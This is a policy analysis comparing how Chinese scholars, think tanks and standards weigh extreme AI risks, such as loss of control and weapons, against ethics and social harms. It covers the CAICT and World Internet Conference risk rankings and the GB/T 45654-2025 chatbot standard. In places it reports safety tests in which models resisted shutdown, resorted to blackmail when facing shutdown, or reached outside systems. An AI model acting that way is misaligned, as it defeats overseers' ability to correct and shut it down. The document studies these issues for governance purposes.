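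Zhou's safety valve depends on a law that China has not passed and that legal scholars disagree about. The editors of a 2024 symposium that included *人工智能法* ("An AI Law"), by Zhou, Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, wrote that the mainstream scholarly view favored faster AI legislation, but that scholars still disputed its aims, structure and rules. By late 2025, Zhou acknowledged that China's legal community had no consensus on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law. Opinion may have changed, or the editors may have overstated the agreement, as they were introducing essays on the necessity and feasibility of such a law.

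### Agile governance

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, doubts that careful, comprehensive legislation can work for AI. He chairs the national expert committee that issued the 2019 principles and the 2021 ethical norms, and he is one of the main originators of the idea of "agile governance". In a conversation with Kuo in *Agile Governance* (2026), he said that regulators traditionally study a problem thoroughly, consult everyone concerned and try to leave no gaps, but that the technology has changed by the time they finish. He wants them to act faster and accept that their rules will be incomplete. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

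Regulators who act quickly still need a way to choose rules. To provide one, Xue, Jia and Zhao (2024), in *人工智能敏捷治理实践* ("The Practice of Agile AI Governance"), compare how AI has developed in different fields and how other countries govern it. They sort AI's risks into classes and match each class with a set of policy tools. A regulator would start with an industry's characteristics, identify the appropriate risk class and choose a combination of tools from the matching set.

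This method suits risks that come from particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. Loss of control is harder to address this way, because a general-purpose model could escape from a laboratory before any industry had adopted it. Incomplete rules also make sense only if officials can correct them after something goes wrong.

In a July 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the "most concerning". He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to appear. He also said humanity must keep ultimate control and avoid a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers.

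That last demand is closer to a prohibition than to agile adjustment. The two are compatible if regulators reserve their strictest tools for the few mistakes they could not undo, but Xue did not say in the interview which tool would prevent self-improvement. He said more people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause, but when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement instead of answering.

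### Biological weapons and trust between rivals

Scholars of international relations pay more attention to what people might do with AI. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has written at length about AI and biological weapons. She argues that models stripped of their safeguards through further training could help people with little expertise obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material, which would make bioterrorism easier. In her view, international law offers little protection because there is no binding treaty specifically on AI and the Biological Weapons Convention has no legally binding verification system. Rivalry between the great powers makes both problems harder to fix.

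Xiao recommends more cooperation through the United Nations and thinks AI could improve early warning and emergency decisions. She also regrets that developing countries struggle to access biological databases that matter for safety. The same data might help an attacker, so wider access would need its own controls.

Her essay stands out because many Chinese documents treat this danger as a matter of forbidden information. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Chinese texts mention biological and chemical risks less than American ones do. A CAICT report, for example, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography under content security. A filter on a chatbot's answers might satisfy that approach, but it would not stop someone who had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards, which is Xiao's concern.

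Security specialists have also written about catastrophe. In December 2024, an official at a research center within the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has close ties to the national security authorities, wrote that scientific innovation could trigger catastrophes and recommended measures to keep AI out of CBRN weapons. The essay, which Concordia AI summarizes, also listed slower development than other countries as a risk and did not directly discuss loss of control. By late 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, an expert from a leading national security think tank was warning that people could lose control of AI.

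Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, thinks that China and the United States must trust each other to "address the existential risks of AI". Each country has reason to fear that the other will keep racing if it slows down, so neither can solve the problem alone. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes more specific recommendations: joint risk assessment, coordination against malicious users and more academic exchange. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, but this agreement falls far short of the trust Xiao considers necessary.

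### The case against extreme-risk talk

Some Chinese scholars think warnings about extreme risk come too early to guide legislation. *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach*, a May 2026 essay from the Fudan University research center CGAIG, says that the broader effects of many new things become visible only after about ten years. It recommends legislating quickly but in small steps, so that each rule is based on experience.

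*中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, warns against regulation driven by "risk anxiety" (風險焦慮). It argues that worries about discrimination, privacy, jobs and AI that might one day dominate humanity lead people to demand early, strict and comprehensive rules, as if all these dangers would arrive together and every AI system were alike. The essay traces many of the risks to a mismatch between a system's ability (*neng*, 能) and its wisdom (*zhi*, 智), the two halves of the Chinese word for intelligence. It therefore argues that lawmakers should match both to the task people give the system.

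This is a reasonable objection to long lists of risks, but it does not rule out the extreme ones, because a superintelligence with poor judgment would be an extreme mismatch between ability and wisdom.

Supporters of early action reply that there won't be time for a decade of observation. Zhou Hui rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, because AI's risks are systemic. Xue says that societies had decades or even a century to adapt to earlier technologies, whereas a new one can now arrive "like a tsunami". Which approach is better depends on whether the first serious failure will be small enough to learn from. If it will be, as with most faulty products, the Fudan center's gradual approach is sensible, but if it might not be, Zhou and Xue are right to want protections in advance.

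Another objection is that discussing extreme risks distracts people from present harms. Western critics often make this argument, but it is harder to attribute to a named Chinese scholar. Zhang Bo came close to making it before ChatGPT, when he called AI's flaws "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern", citing biased algorithms and deepfakes. But he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a consciousness of its own, so he evidently thinks both kinds of risk deserve attention.

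Zeng Yi's research center has answered the related charge that such warnings hold back AI. *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) argues that controlling safety risks makes development steadier and healthier. It adds that the need to maximize AI's benefits is no reason to ignore its risks. This reply works for precautions that do little to slow AI, but it is less convincing for a pause, which delays AI's benefits by design, even if the delay is worthwhile.

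The most distinctive Chinese objection concerns American power. Dong, who works at the same Tsinghua center as Xiao Qian, asks why countries sign declarations and then go back to competing if AI threatens everyone's survival, and answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove which AI danger is the greatest. Dong argues that governments, companies and professions therefore promote the definition that makes them most useful, starting with a story about risk and then identifying a technical threat that fits it.

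Dong is probably right that definitions of risk can serve interests, but a warning that helps an American company can still be true. The puzzle is also weak evidence that the danger is exaggerated, because countries raced to build nuclear weapons too, and Dong describes their dangers as objective. Dong accepts part of this reply, writing that calling a risk constructed does not deny reality and that technical research and contingency plans remain essential. Instead of a single global agreement, Dong recommends "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different models and learn from one another. That could work well for chatbots or hiring software, but it would work badly for a system whose escape from one country would endanger all the others.

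Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, whose work Arcesati and Creemers discuss, argue that the United States uses its lead in AI to preserve its hegemony, and they fear a world divided between countries that have AI and countries that do not. They also warn about manipulation of public opinion, leaks of sensitive data, crime and mass unemployment. They suggest that China create regional organizations that share training data and technology. They object to American control of the technology, while Dong objects to American influence over how people describe its dangers. The two arguments lead to different policies, since more sharing would reduce American control but could make dangerous models easier to obtain.

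### What the 2024 study of expert statements can show

Wasil and Durgin's study is a common starting point for claims about Chinese expert opinion. They compared public statements by American and Chinese experts and officials, looking for those that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. For the Chinese statements, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, then added terms they found in the results, such as 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment"). They prioritized government officials and senior academics at institutions that advise the government. Durgin translated the texts that had no English translation.

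They found that experts in both countries had expressed concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and systems that escape human control, but that the Chinese material paid more attention to politically forbidden content. They described the Chinese scholars worried about existential risk as an "influential minority", which is plausible, but they did not count how many scholars don't share that worry.

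The Chinese evidence is thin. The section on safety contains seven quotations. Three come from a single TC260 document, and two of those are about illegal or politically forbidden content. The other four come from the Peking University paper, Fang Binxing, Zeng Yi and Zhang Yaqin. In his quotation, Zhang compares AI to nuclear technology and says that people might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. He expresses unease there but doesn't describe any particular way AI could cause a catastrophe.

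All three of the study's statements by individual scholars come from Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety, a website run by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Wasil and Durgin therefore chose from statements about safety that the site's compilers had already selected.

Wasil and Durgin acknowledge these limits. They call their method subjective and say it was not meant to be comprehensive. They also say they did not try to describe debates about how likely extreme risks are. The study could therefore have left out a professor who wrote at length about AGI but considered it a fantasy.

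Quotations like these can show that influential people hold a view, but not how common it is, because that requires knowing how many people disagree or have no opinion. Twenty worried professors could come from a group of forty or a group of ten thousand. MIRI's collection of "promising signals" has the same limitation.

### How common is each view?

Limited evidence suggests that many Chinese AI researchers are more skeptical than the scholars whom foreigners quote. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees familiar with Chinese research circles reported widespread skepticism about an intelligence explosion. One described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said they just wanted to make money. These are secondhand impressions from a few people, and the study calls its international comparisons speculative.

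The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) found that students ranked AI last among existential threats. A second version of the *Survey* reports that when the same respondents were asked about harms from AI, they worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk, which came ahead of inequality and bias. They could therefore seem unconcerned or fairly worried, depending on the question. About 61 percent thought that AI would not develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

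Surveys of the public are even less informative about academics. A poll of 47 countries, cited in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), found that 69 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. People can hold that view and still fear a rare disaster. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), a comparison of Germany and China, every Chinese respondent gave criminal misuse of AI the highest possible risk score, which suggests that very few people answered that question. AI surpassing human intelligence scored far lower, at 40 percent, the same as AI supervising private life.

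Researchers have counted topics in Chinese AI policies, but these counts don't measure scholars' views. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025), in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* ("Structural Features and Optimization Paths of China's AI Governance Policies"), analyzed policy texts from 2017 to 2024, concentrating on data, algorithms and computing power. They introduce the subject by citing concerns about privacy, data abuse, discrimination, information bubbles and jobs. Zang, Ding and Li, in *The Quantitative Evaluation and Optimization Path of China's Artificial Intelligence Policies*, found that national and provincial policies concentrate on economic and social goals and give little attention to national security. Neither study compares extreme risk with ethics.

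No published survey of Chinese AI researchers or count of Chinese-language journal articles appears to make that comparison. A useful count would start from a defined set of journals and years and include AI articles that don't mention risk. Otherwise it would repeat the selection problem in Wasil and Durgin's study.

Keywords alone would not be enough, because *shikong* and *anquan* are ambiguous. Other terms could also be miscounted. In the 2023 interview, Zeng said that fast development could turn potential risks into 实存风险, which means "actual risks" in that sentence, but a keyword search might count it as "existential risks". At least two people would need to read a random sample of the articles and record whether each author accepts, rejects or merely mentions an extreme risk, and how much of the article concerns it. They would then need to check how often they agreed.

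Some works would fit both categories. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues' *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026), for example, treats artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a subject for ethics. It comes from the Fudan center that had recommended legislating in small steps a month earlier.

Even a careful count would measure only what scholars are willing to publish. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that experts generally avoid contradicting the Party's position but have considerable freedom where the leaders have not settled on one. Some may also speak about AI safety to join an international circle of farsighted scientists, and Zhang Bo has a commercial interest as chief scientist of an AI security company. The New York Times reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and suggests that officials may be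 silencing pessimists. Scholars therefore face pressure both to voice concern and to withhold it. Those pressures may have shifted in July 2026, when Xi publicly warned about loss of control and made the phrase safer to use.

An anonymous survey would avoid some of these problems. It would need a random sample of researchers at Chinese universities and companies, drawn from a list such as people who have published at major AI conferences, and a record of who declined to answer. Respondents should answer separate questions about how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much effort it deserves, because a researcher might consider human extinction very unlikely and still want more work on preventing it.

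## How do Chinese expert assessments rank extreme risks against ethics and social harms?

A few Chinese expert bodies have assessed the likelihood, severity and urgency of AI risks separately. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranked loss of control by artificial general intelligence (AGI) below data leaks from chatbots. A year later, an expert group at the World Internet Conference judged crime, false information and failures in critical systems to be the most pressing AI risks. It also urged caution about developing superintelligence until there is adequate evidence that people can control it. Both bodies thought the consequences of losing control could be severe, but they weighted that severity differently.

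### CAICT's three variables

CAICT published its scheme in a report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the scheme prioritizes risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. Maturity seems to mean how far the technology behind a risk has developed, since CAICT's examples rate chatbots high and AGI low.

An assessor using the scheme would ask how much harm a risk could do, how likely that harm is in the near term, and whether the technology already exists in a usable form. The answers together set the priority:

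- **High:** severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. CAICT names no specific examples.
- **Medium:** data leaks by chatbots in certain industries. Their severity is relatively low, but their likelihood and maturity are high.
- **Medium-low:** self-awareness and loss of control in AGI. The severity is very high, but the near-term likelihood and the maturity are low.
- **Low:** for example, risks from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage, or risks with a limited reach even online.

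Because a data leak is a privacy harm, the scheme directly compares an extreme risk with a social harm, and it ranks the social harm higher. But this is only one comparison, and the examples leave out discrimination and unemployment. The report also doesn't discuss CBRN weapons, so the scheme doesn't show where CAICT would rank AI-aided weapons. The omission surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the importance of CBRN risks.

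Two of the variables lower AGI's risk ranking for nearly the same reason. CAICT regards AGI as undeveloped, which lowers its maturity rating. This also lowers its likelihood rating, because an undeveloped technology is unlikely to do harm soon.

Concordia AI describes no formula for combining severity, likelihood and maturity. A simple scoring exercise, which is illustrative and not CAICT's method, shows how much depends on likelihood and maturity. Suppose an assessor scores severity from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), scores each of the other two from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and adds the points.

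| Illustrative case | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot data leak | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| AGI loss of control, with CAICT's ratings | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The same, with medium likelihood | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| The same, with medium likelihood and maturity | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| The same, with high likelihood and maturity | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

CAICT's own ratings put the data leak slightly ahead of loss of control. Raising the likelihood of losing control by one step produces a tie, and raising its maturity by one step as well puts loss of control first. Multiplying the points instead gives the leak 9 and loss of control 4. Loss of control then rises to 8 with one step up in likelihood, and to 16 with a step up in both. If its likelihood and maturity were both high, loss of control would meet CAICT's description of a high-priority risk without any scoring.

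Either way, the exercise scores a catastrophe as at most four times as bad as a leak, which is implausible. Any scale with only a few grades of severity has this problem and tends to rank rare disasters too low.

CAICT soon had some reason to reconsider the low ratings. Its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"), published in January 2026, cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials. It also cites a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84 percent of the time when it faced shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, so they are weak evidence that AGI will escape human control. But they involved existing models, and if refusing to shut down counts as an early form of loss of control, the risk's maturity is no longer low.

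The January report does not rank risks by priority. It discusses these results separately from the distant prospect of AI that surpasses human intelligence or becomes self-aware, which it covers in a paragraph at the end and says deserves close attention. Most of the report is practical advice for companies. It notes that international concern has moved from large-scale risks to the ones that hold back industry, and says that bias, invented facts, emotional dependence and contaminated data have worsened as AI spreads.

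These priorities make sense for a think tank that advises an industry ministry. According to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, the four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance and two ministries. CAICT's testing has also concentrated on present dangers. For example, it assessed 15 Chinese coding models and rated two as high risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

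Although CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low ranking, it rated the severity as very high and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as AI becomes more capable. The ranking still matters because a regulator with limited staff and money will probably start with the risks at the top of the list.

### Two reports from the World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, is China's most prominent forum on internet governance. In November 2025 its AI safety program published *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系* ("Building a Global AI Safety and Governance System for the Common Well-being of Humanity"). Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the work, and about 40 experts contributed.

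Early on, the report emphasizes harms that have already occurred, citing 11,079 cyberattacks recorded by the European Union's cybersecurity agency in the year to June 2024 and a 118 percent rise in deepfakes in 2024. The first figure covers cyberattacks in general, so it is weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

The paper also discusses extreme risks at length. According to Concordia AI's summary, it argues that AI could threaten strategic stability and "even human survival". It covers CBRN weapons, missiles, and loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence. Its strongest recommendations address these dangers and call for countries to restrict the use of AI in sensitive weapons fields, share early warnings, and agree on emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the release of models.

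Concordia AI thought the report could influence the CAC because the conference and the regulator are closely linked. But official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, so the warning came from experts rather than political leaders.

The World Internet Conference's 2026 edition, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, ranks risks more explicitly. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh again helped lead it, and most of the writing group came from Zeng's Beijing institute, two Beijing universities and the conference. The contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, as well as from foreign universities and nonprofits. CAICT staff also contributed, so the report is not a wholly independent check on CAICT's ranking. The report states that its conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country.

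They divide the risks of frontier AI into five areas and assess each one in words:

| Risk area | Examples | Evidence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents, growing fast | Substantial |
| Information integrity | Deepfakes, false and misleading content | Continuing spread; unreliable detection | Substantial, with a growing reach |
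| Critical systems | Failures or overreliance in health care, finance and energy | More high-risk uses | Increasing, with potentially significant effects |
| Social cognition and structure | Changes in jobs, education and independent judgment | Long-term effects still emerging | Limited now, but accumulating |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, spread of dangerous capabilities | Mainly tests of models and expert judgment | Emerging, with severe potential consequences |

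The authors judge the first three areas to be the most pressing now. They based this on safety tests of models, incident records and expert opinion, and gave no numerical scores. The incident records came from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the media in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026.

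The authors warn that these numbers depend on press coverage and on how the monitor collects reports. Incident counts also give more weight to frequent harms such as fraud, which add to the total each time a newspaper reports them, and leave out catastrophes that have never happened, however severe they would be.

This ranking separates different ethics and social harms. False information is in the pressing group, while effects on jobs, education and emotional life are in the fourth area. Current harm in that area is described as limited, whereas actual harms in the catastrophic area are described as "emerging". Extreme risk therefore ranks as less pressing at present than deepfakes, but not clearly less pressing than unemployment.

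Weapons risks appear in two categories. Helping someone find dangerous knowledge is classed as misuse, while the wider spread of dangerous capabilities is classed as a catastrophic risk. The discussion of biological misuse relies on the statement from the April 2026 London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and cites no actual attack.

The evidence of emerging harm from loss of control comes from tests that affected real systems. One is the OpenAI case that Meng Fanzhe described in the *People's Daily*. In others, Anthropic's models reached external systems because the company had misconfigured its test environments.

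The ranking excludes military AI, which the authors acknowledge is an important part of AI safety. It therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and mistakes by military AI in a crisis between nuclear powers. Including them could have made catastrophic risk more prominent.

### Urgency, severity and acting in advance

Ranking by urgency puts the World Internet Conference report's most pressing areas first, because it favors harms that people can reduce by acting today. If criminals are using cloned voices to rob thousands of people a week, for example, every week of delay creates more victims. Catastrophic and existential risks come first in a ranking by severity, which favors the outcome that would do the most damage, even if it may never happen.

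The authors use both measures to decide how to respond. For them, urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how many people the harm could reach, how long it could last and whether anyone could reverse it. The combinations produce four kinds of response:

- Harm that is urgent but fairly localized, such as a wave of fraud, calls for a rapid response to stop it from spreading.
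- Widespread harm that builds up slowly, such as damage to learning, calls for long-term monitoring and early changes in how people use AI.
- Urgent harm that would be widespread and hard to reverse calls for safeguards before release.
- Minor harm that is easy to correct needs only routine management.

The paper places advances that could lead to superintelligence in the third group, even though it treats the likelihood of catastrophe as uncertain, because its definition of urgency includes the time available to intervene. If people might have only hours to stop a system after it escaped, most of the useful work would have to come earlier. CAICT's scheme lowers the priority of a danger that seems unlikely in the near term, whereas the paper's scheme can raise the priority of such a danger if there would be little time to react.

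They argue for acting before release because nobody could undo a catastrophe, whereas a company can correct a faulty customer-service bot after complaints. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities in advance and set thresholds for action. Poor results could lead to restrictions or a delayed release. They also want developers to keep ways for people to take over, restore an earlier version or shut the system down.

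The report says developers whose work might lead to superintelligence should proceed "cautiously" until they have established adequate safety and controllability. This is milder than Zeng's own position in April 2026. The report doesn't say who would decide whether the safety was adequate, and a company could continue its research as long as it was cautious.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also show a weakness in the focus on release. They happened during tests, so a safety check just before release would have come too late. The call for caution also covers research and development, but most of the listed safeguards concern release and use.

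### Can anyone estimate the likelihood?

Likelihood estimates are weak for events that have never happened. Insurers can estimate next year's car accidents from millions of past ones, but there are no comparable records of AI systems permanently escaping human control. "Low likelihood" may therefore mean only that the event has not happened yet, in which case CAICT's medium-low rating depends heavily on a likelihood that nobody can calculate.

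CAICT concedes much of this in its January 2026 report. It says that companies struggle to calculate the probability of events such as AI replacing workers or someone using AI in biochemical weapons. It also acknowledges that its own knowledge is limited, since its analysis relies on current technology and on risks that have already appeared. In response, it proposes a "dynamic" view of AI safety, in which people revise their assessments as the technology changes. The November scheme's call for long-term monitoring follows the same logic.

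This reply has the same weakness as agile governance: after a sudden leap in AI's abilities, a revised rating could come too late.

The World Internet Conference paper relies less on likelihood. It describes the likelihood of catastrophe and the conditions that could trigger it as still uncertain, sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, and recommends regular reviews. Under its scheme, precautions make sense if the harm would be irreversible and the time to respond short, even without a reliable probability. This is the stronger answer, but people can imagine endless irreversible disasters, so regulators still need a way to decide which deserve attention. The paper's best tool for that is testing models for the relevant capabilities.

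Social harms are also uncertain. A Bank of Korea study found that 285,000 fewer young people were in work in June 2026 than four years earlier. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, but the bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in hiring. Evidence on education is firmer. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, those who had used an AI tutor that gave direct answers scored about 17 percent lower on later exams taken without it than students who had never used AI.

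In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025), a scholar of international relations at Peking University, classifies AI risks by how high they are and how easily people can identify them. Technical faults are usually easy to identify, while complex interactions and long-term, indirect effects are not. An assessor who ranks only what is easy to identify may therefore underrate the gradual loss of both human control and jobs. Qi also argues that countries perceive the same risk differently, which makes some more willing than others to cooperate and adopt safeguards.

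Other Chinese scholars have tried to make rankings more systematic. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance"), by Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts the risks of language models into high, medium and low. Fang Binxing, who warned in 2020 that AI might come to fight human beings, is a co-author. The paper adapts DREAD, a computer security method that in its standard form scores a threat on how much damage it does, how easily an attacker could repeat, exploit or discover it, and how many users it affects. The paper's method draws on real security cases, which helps with known attacks but offers little guidance on unprecedented events.

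Weng, the doctoral student who asked lawmakers to imagine an AI "Chernobyl", starts from the worst case instead. He argues that ordinary risk control covers how harm occurs and what results, but gives too little weight to who or what causes it and how it affects the future. His approach doesn't require a precise probability, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide how to divide a budget between preventing such a disaster and stopping current fraud.

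### How prepared are countries?

The World Internet Conference paper also examines how well 24 countries, including China and the United States, have prepared for frontier AI risks. It uses public information available by August 31, 2026, and rates each country on 22 indicators, using five tiers. The top two tiers mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The paper gives no country an overall score or rank.

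| Capability | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating AI standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Safety research and risk modeling* | Nearly half |
| Independent verification and compliance reviews* | More than 40% |
| Emergency response and later review | Around 40% |
| Adversarial testing and system-level evaluation* | Fewer than 40% |
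| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises* | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |
| Risk mitigation and control of deployment* | About a fifth |

*\* Capabilities that the authors link to catastrophic and existential risks.*

Fewer than half of the countries have stable arrangements for any of the five capabilities linked to catastrophic risk. Control of deployment is the least common, although the argument for acting before release depends on it.

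Wealthier countries were better prepared overall. China belongs to a group of eight upper-middle-income countries that did fairly well on institutions and risk monitoring but less well on accountability and international cooperation. These results are for the whole group, so they do not show how well prepared China is.

The figures may understate some countries' preparations, because the authors treated an arrangement as absent if they found no public evidence of it. The figures may also overstate readiness for extreme risks, because few of the indicators are specific to those risks. For example, a privacy regulator's suspension of a chatbot can count toward a country's rating for control of deployment, even if no official there has tested whether a model could escape.

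## Which harms do China's rules and company tests address?

China's main binding AI rules cover forbidden content, discrimination, privacy, consumer rights and the protection of children. They do not require developers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Voluntary guidelines, company pledges and some tests come closer to addressing extreme risks. As of November 2026, China had not passed a comprehensive AI law that could make any of these measures mandatory.

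### Rules on algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots

The first AI rules from the CAC and its partner agencies took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms. Platforms must let users switch off personalized recommendations and may not use algorithms to overcharge particular customers. Companies that schedule workers by algorithm, such as food-delivery firms, must protect those workers' pay and rest. The rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to label realistic generated faces, voices and scenes. Providers must also remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Both sets of rules also require safety evaluations for political content and citizens' rights.

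The Interim Measures on generative AI extended this approach to chatbots in August 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider whose model could shape public opinion or mobilize people must register it and pass a security assessment before release. To pass, the provider must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

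This check gives the CAC real power over AI companies, but only over services they offer to the public in China. In a 2025 article in *Science*, which Concordia AI summarizes, Chinese legal scholars and industry experts note that China's rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. A developer could therefore train a very capable model and use it internally for months without an assessment. The Interim Measures would not have covered the 2026 tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside systems.

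Two more sets of binding rules followed in April 2026, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions that ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. The agencies also relaxed parts of the draft, which had required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final text requires only "necessary intervention measures".

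The other rules, from the industry ministry and nine other bodies, require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The rules cover research as well as finished products, so a committee could stop a dangerous experiment before it began. CAICT and another institute still planned to write supporting standards on subjects such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need. Those standards will partly determine whether committees look for that kind of danger.

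### The 31 risks in the national standard

The detailed criteria for assessing chatbots are in GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud helped to draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the public security ministry. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

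| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates socialist core values | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power; promotion of terrorism; pornography; false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Gender, age, ethnicity, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright; disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Invasion of privacy; defamation; harm to physical or mental health |
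| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers; unhelpful answers |

None of the 31 entries explicitly mentions an extreme risk. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent might count as endangering someone's health, or fall under a catch-all entry for content that other laws prohibit. No entry relates to loss of control, so a model that deceived its testers or copied itself to another computer could pass the tests as long as its answers were acceptable.

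Discrimination and personal rights account for 16 of the 31 risks, twice as many as the eight in the group that includes political content. The standard therefore covers more than censorship, although the required tests give political content extra weight. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of those eight risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and update it every week. The standard sets no keyword minimum for the other 14 risks.

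To assess a model, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each content or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. Testers then draw at least 1,000 of these questions and check the model's answers. The model passes if at least 90 percent of its answers contain none of the 31 risks.

Two further question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the other at least 500 it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. Testers take at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first and no more than 5 percent of those from the second.

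These pass marks suit frequent but limited harms. A chatbot can still pass if it gives 100 bad answers in 1,000, or if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. But a single answer that gives a workable way to make a virus more contagious could lead to catastrophic harm.

A few of the standard's other requirements would be useful for more dangerous systems. Companies must inspect models for hidden backdoors, repeat their safety assessments after important updates and prepare emergency measures. They must also keep the training environment separate from the one the public uses. The stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access, so the separation would not necessarily prevent a model from escaping.

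### What happened to the sentence on long-term risks

The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which did mention extreme risks. Its general provisions state that providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. They should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself and modify itself, and watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

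The February 2024 document was not law, but the same chapter directs companies that register under the Interim Measures to carry out the document's safety assessment and submit a report. For a time, the instructions companies followed to get a chatbot approved therefore included a warning about self-copying AI and biological weapons.

However, the warning about long-term risks had no test attached. The assessment covered training data, generated content and refusals, and content was judged against the 2024 document's own list of 31 risks. The document did not explain how to measure a company's attention to self-replication, so a company could not fail for paying too little.

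The 2025 national standard omits the sentence. It has no chapter of general provisions, and neither its requirements nor its list of risks mentions long-term risks, self-replication, or biological or chemical weapons.

The standard does not explain the omission. The drafters may have wanted only requirements that an assessor could check. They may also have thought the subject belonged in TC260's Framework, whose first edition appeared in September 2024 and covered both weapons and loss of control. Either explanation is consistent with officials still worrying about extreme risks. But the change removed those risks from a document tied to product approval and left them in the Framework, which companies can ignore.

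### Emergency plans, the Cybersecurity Law and AI agents

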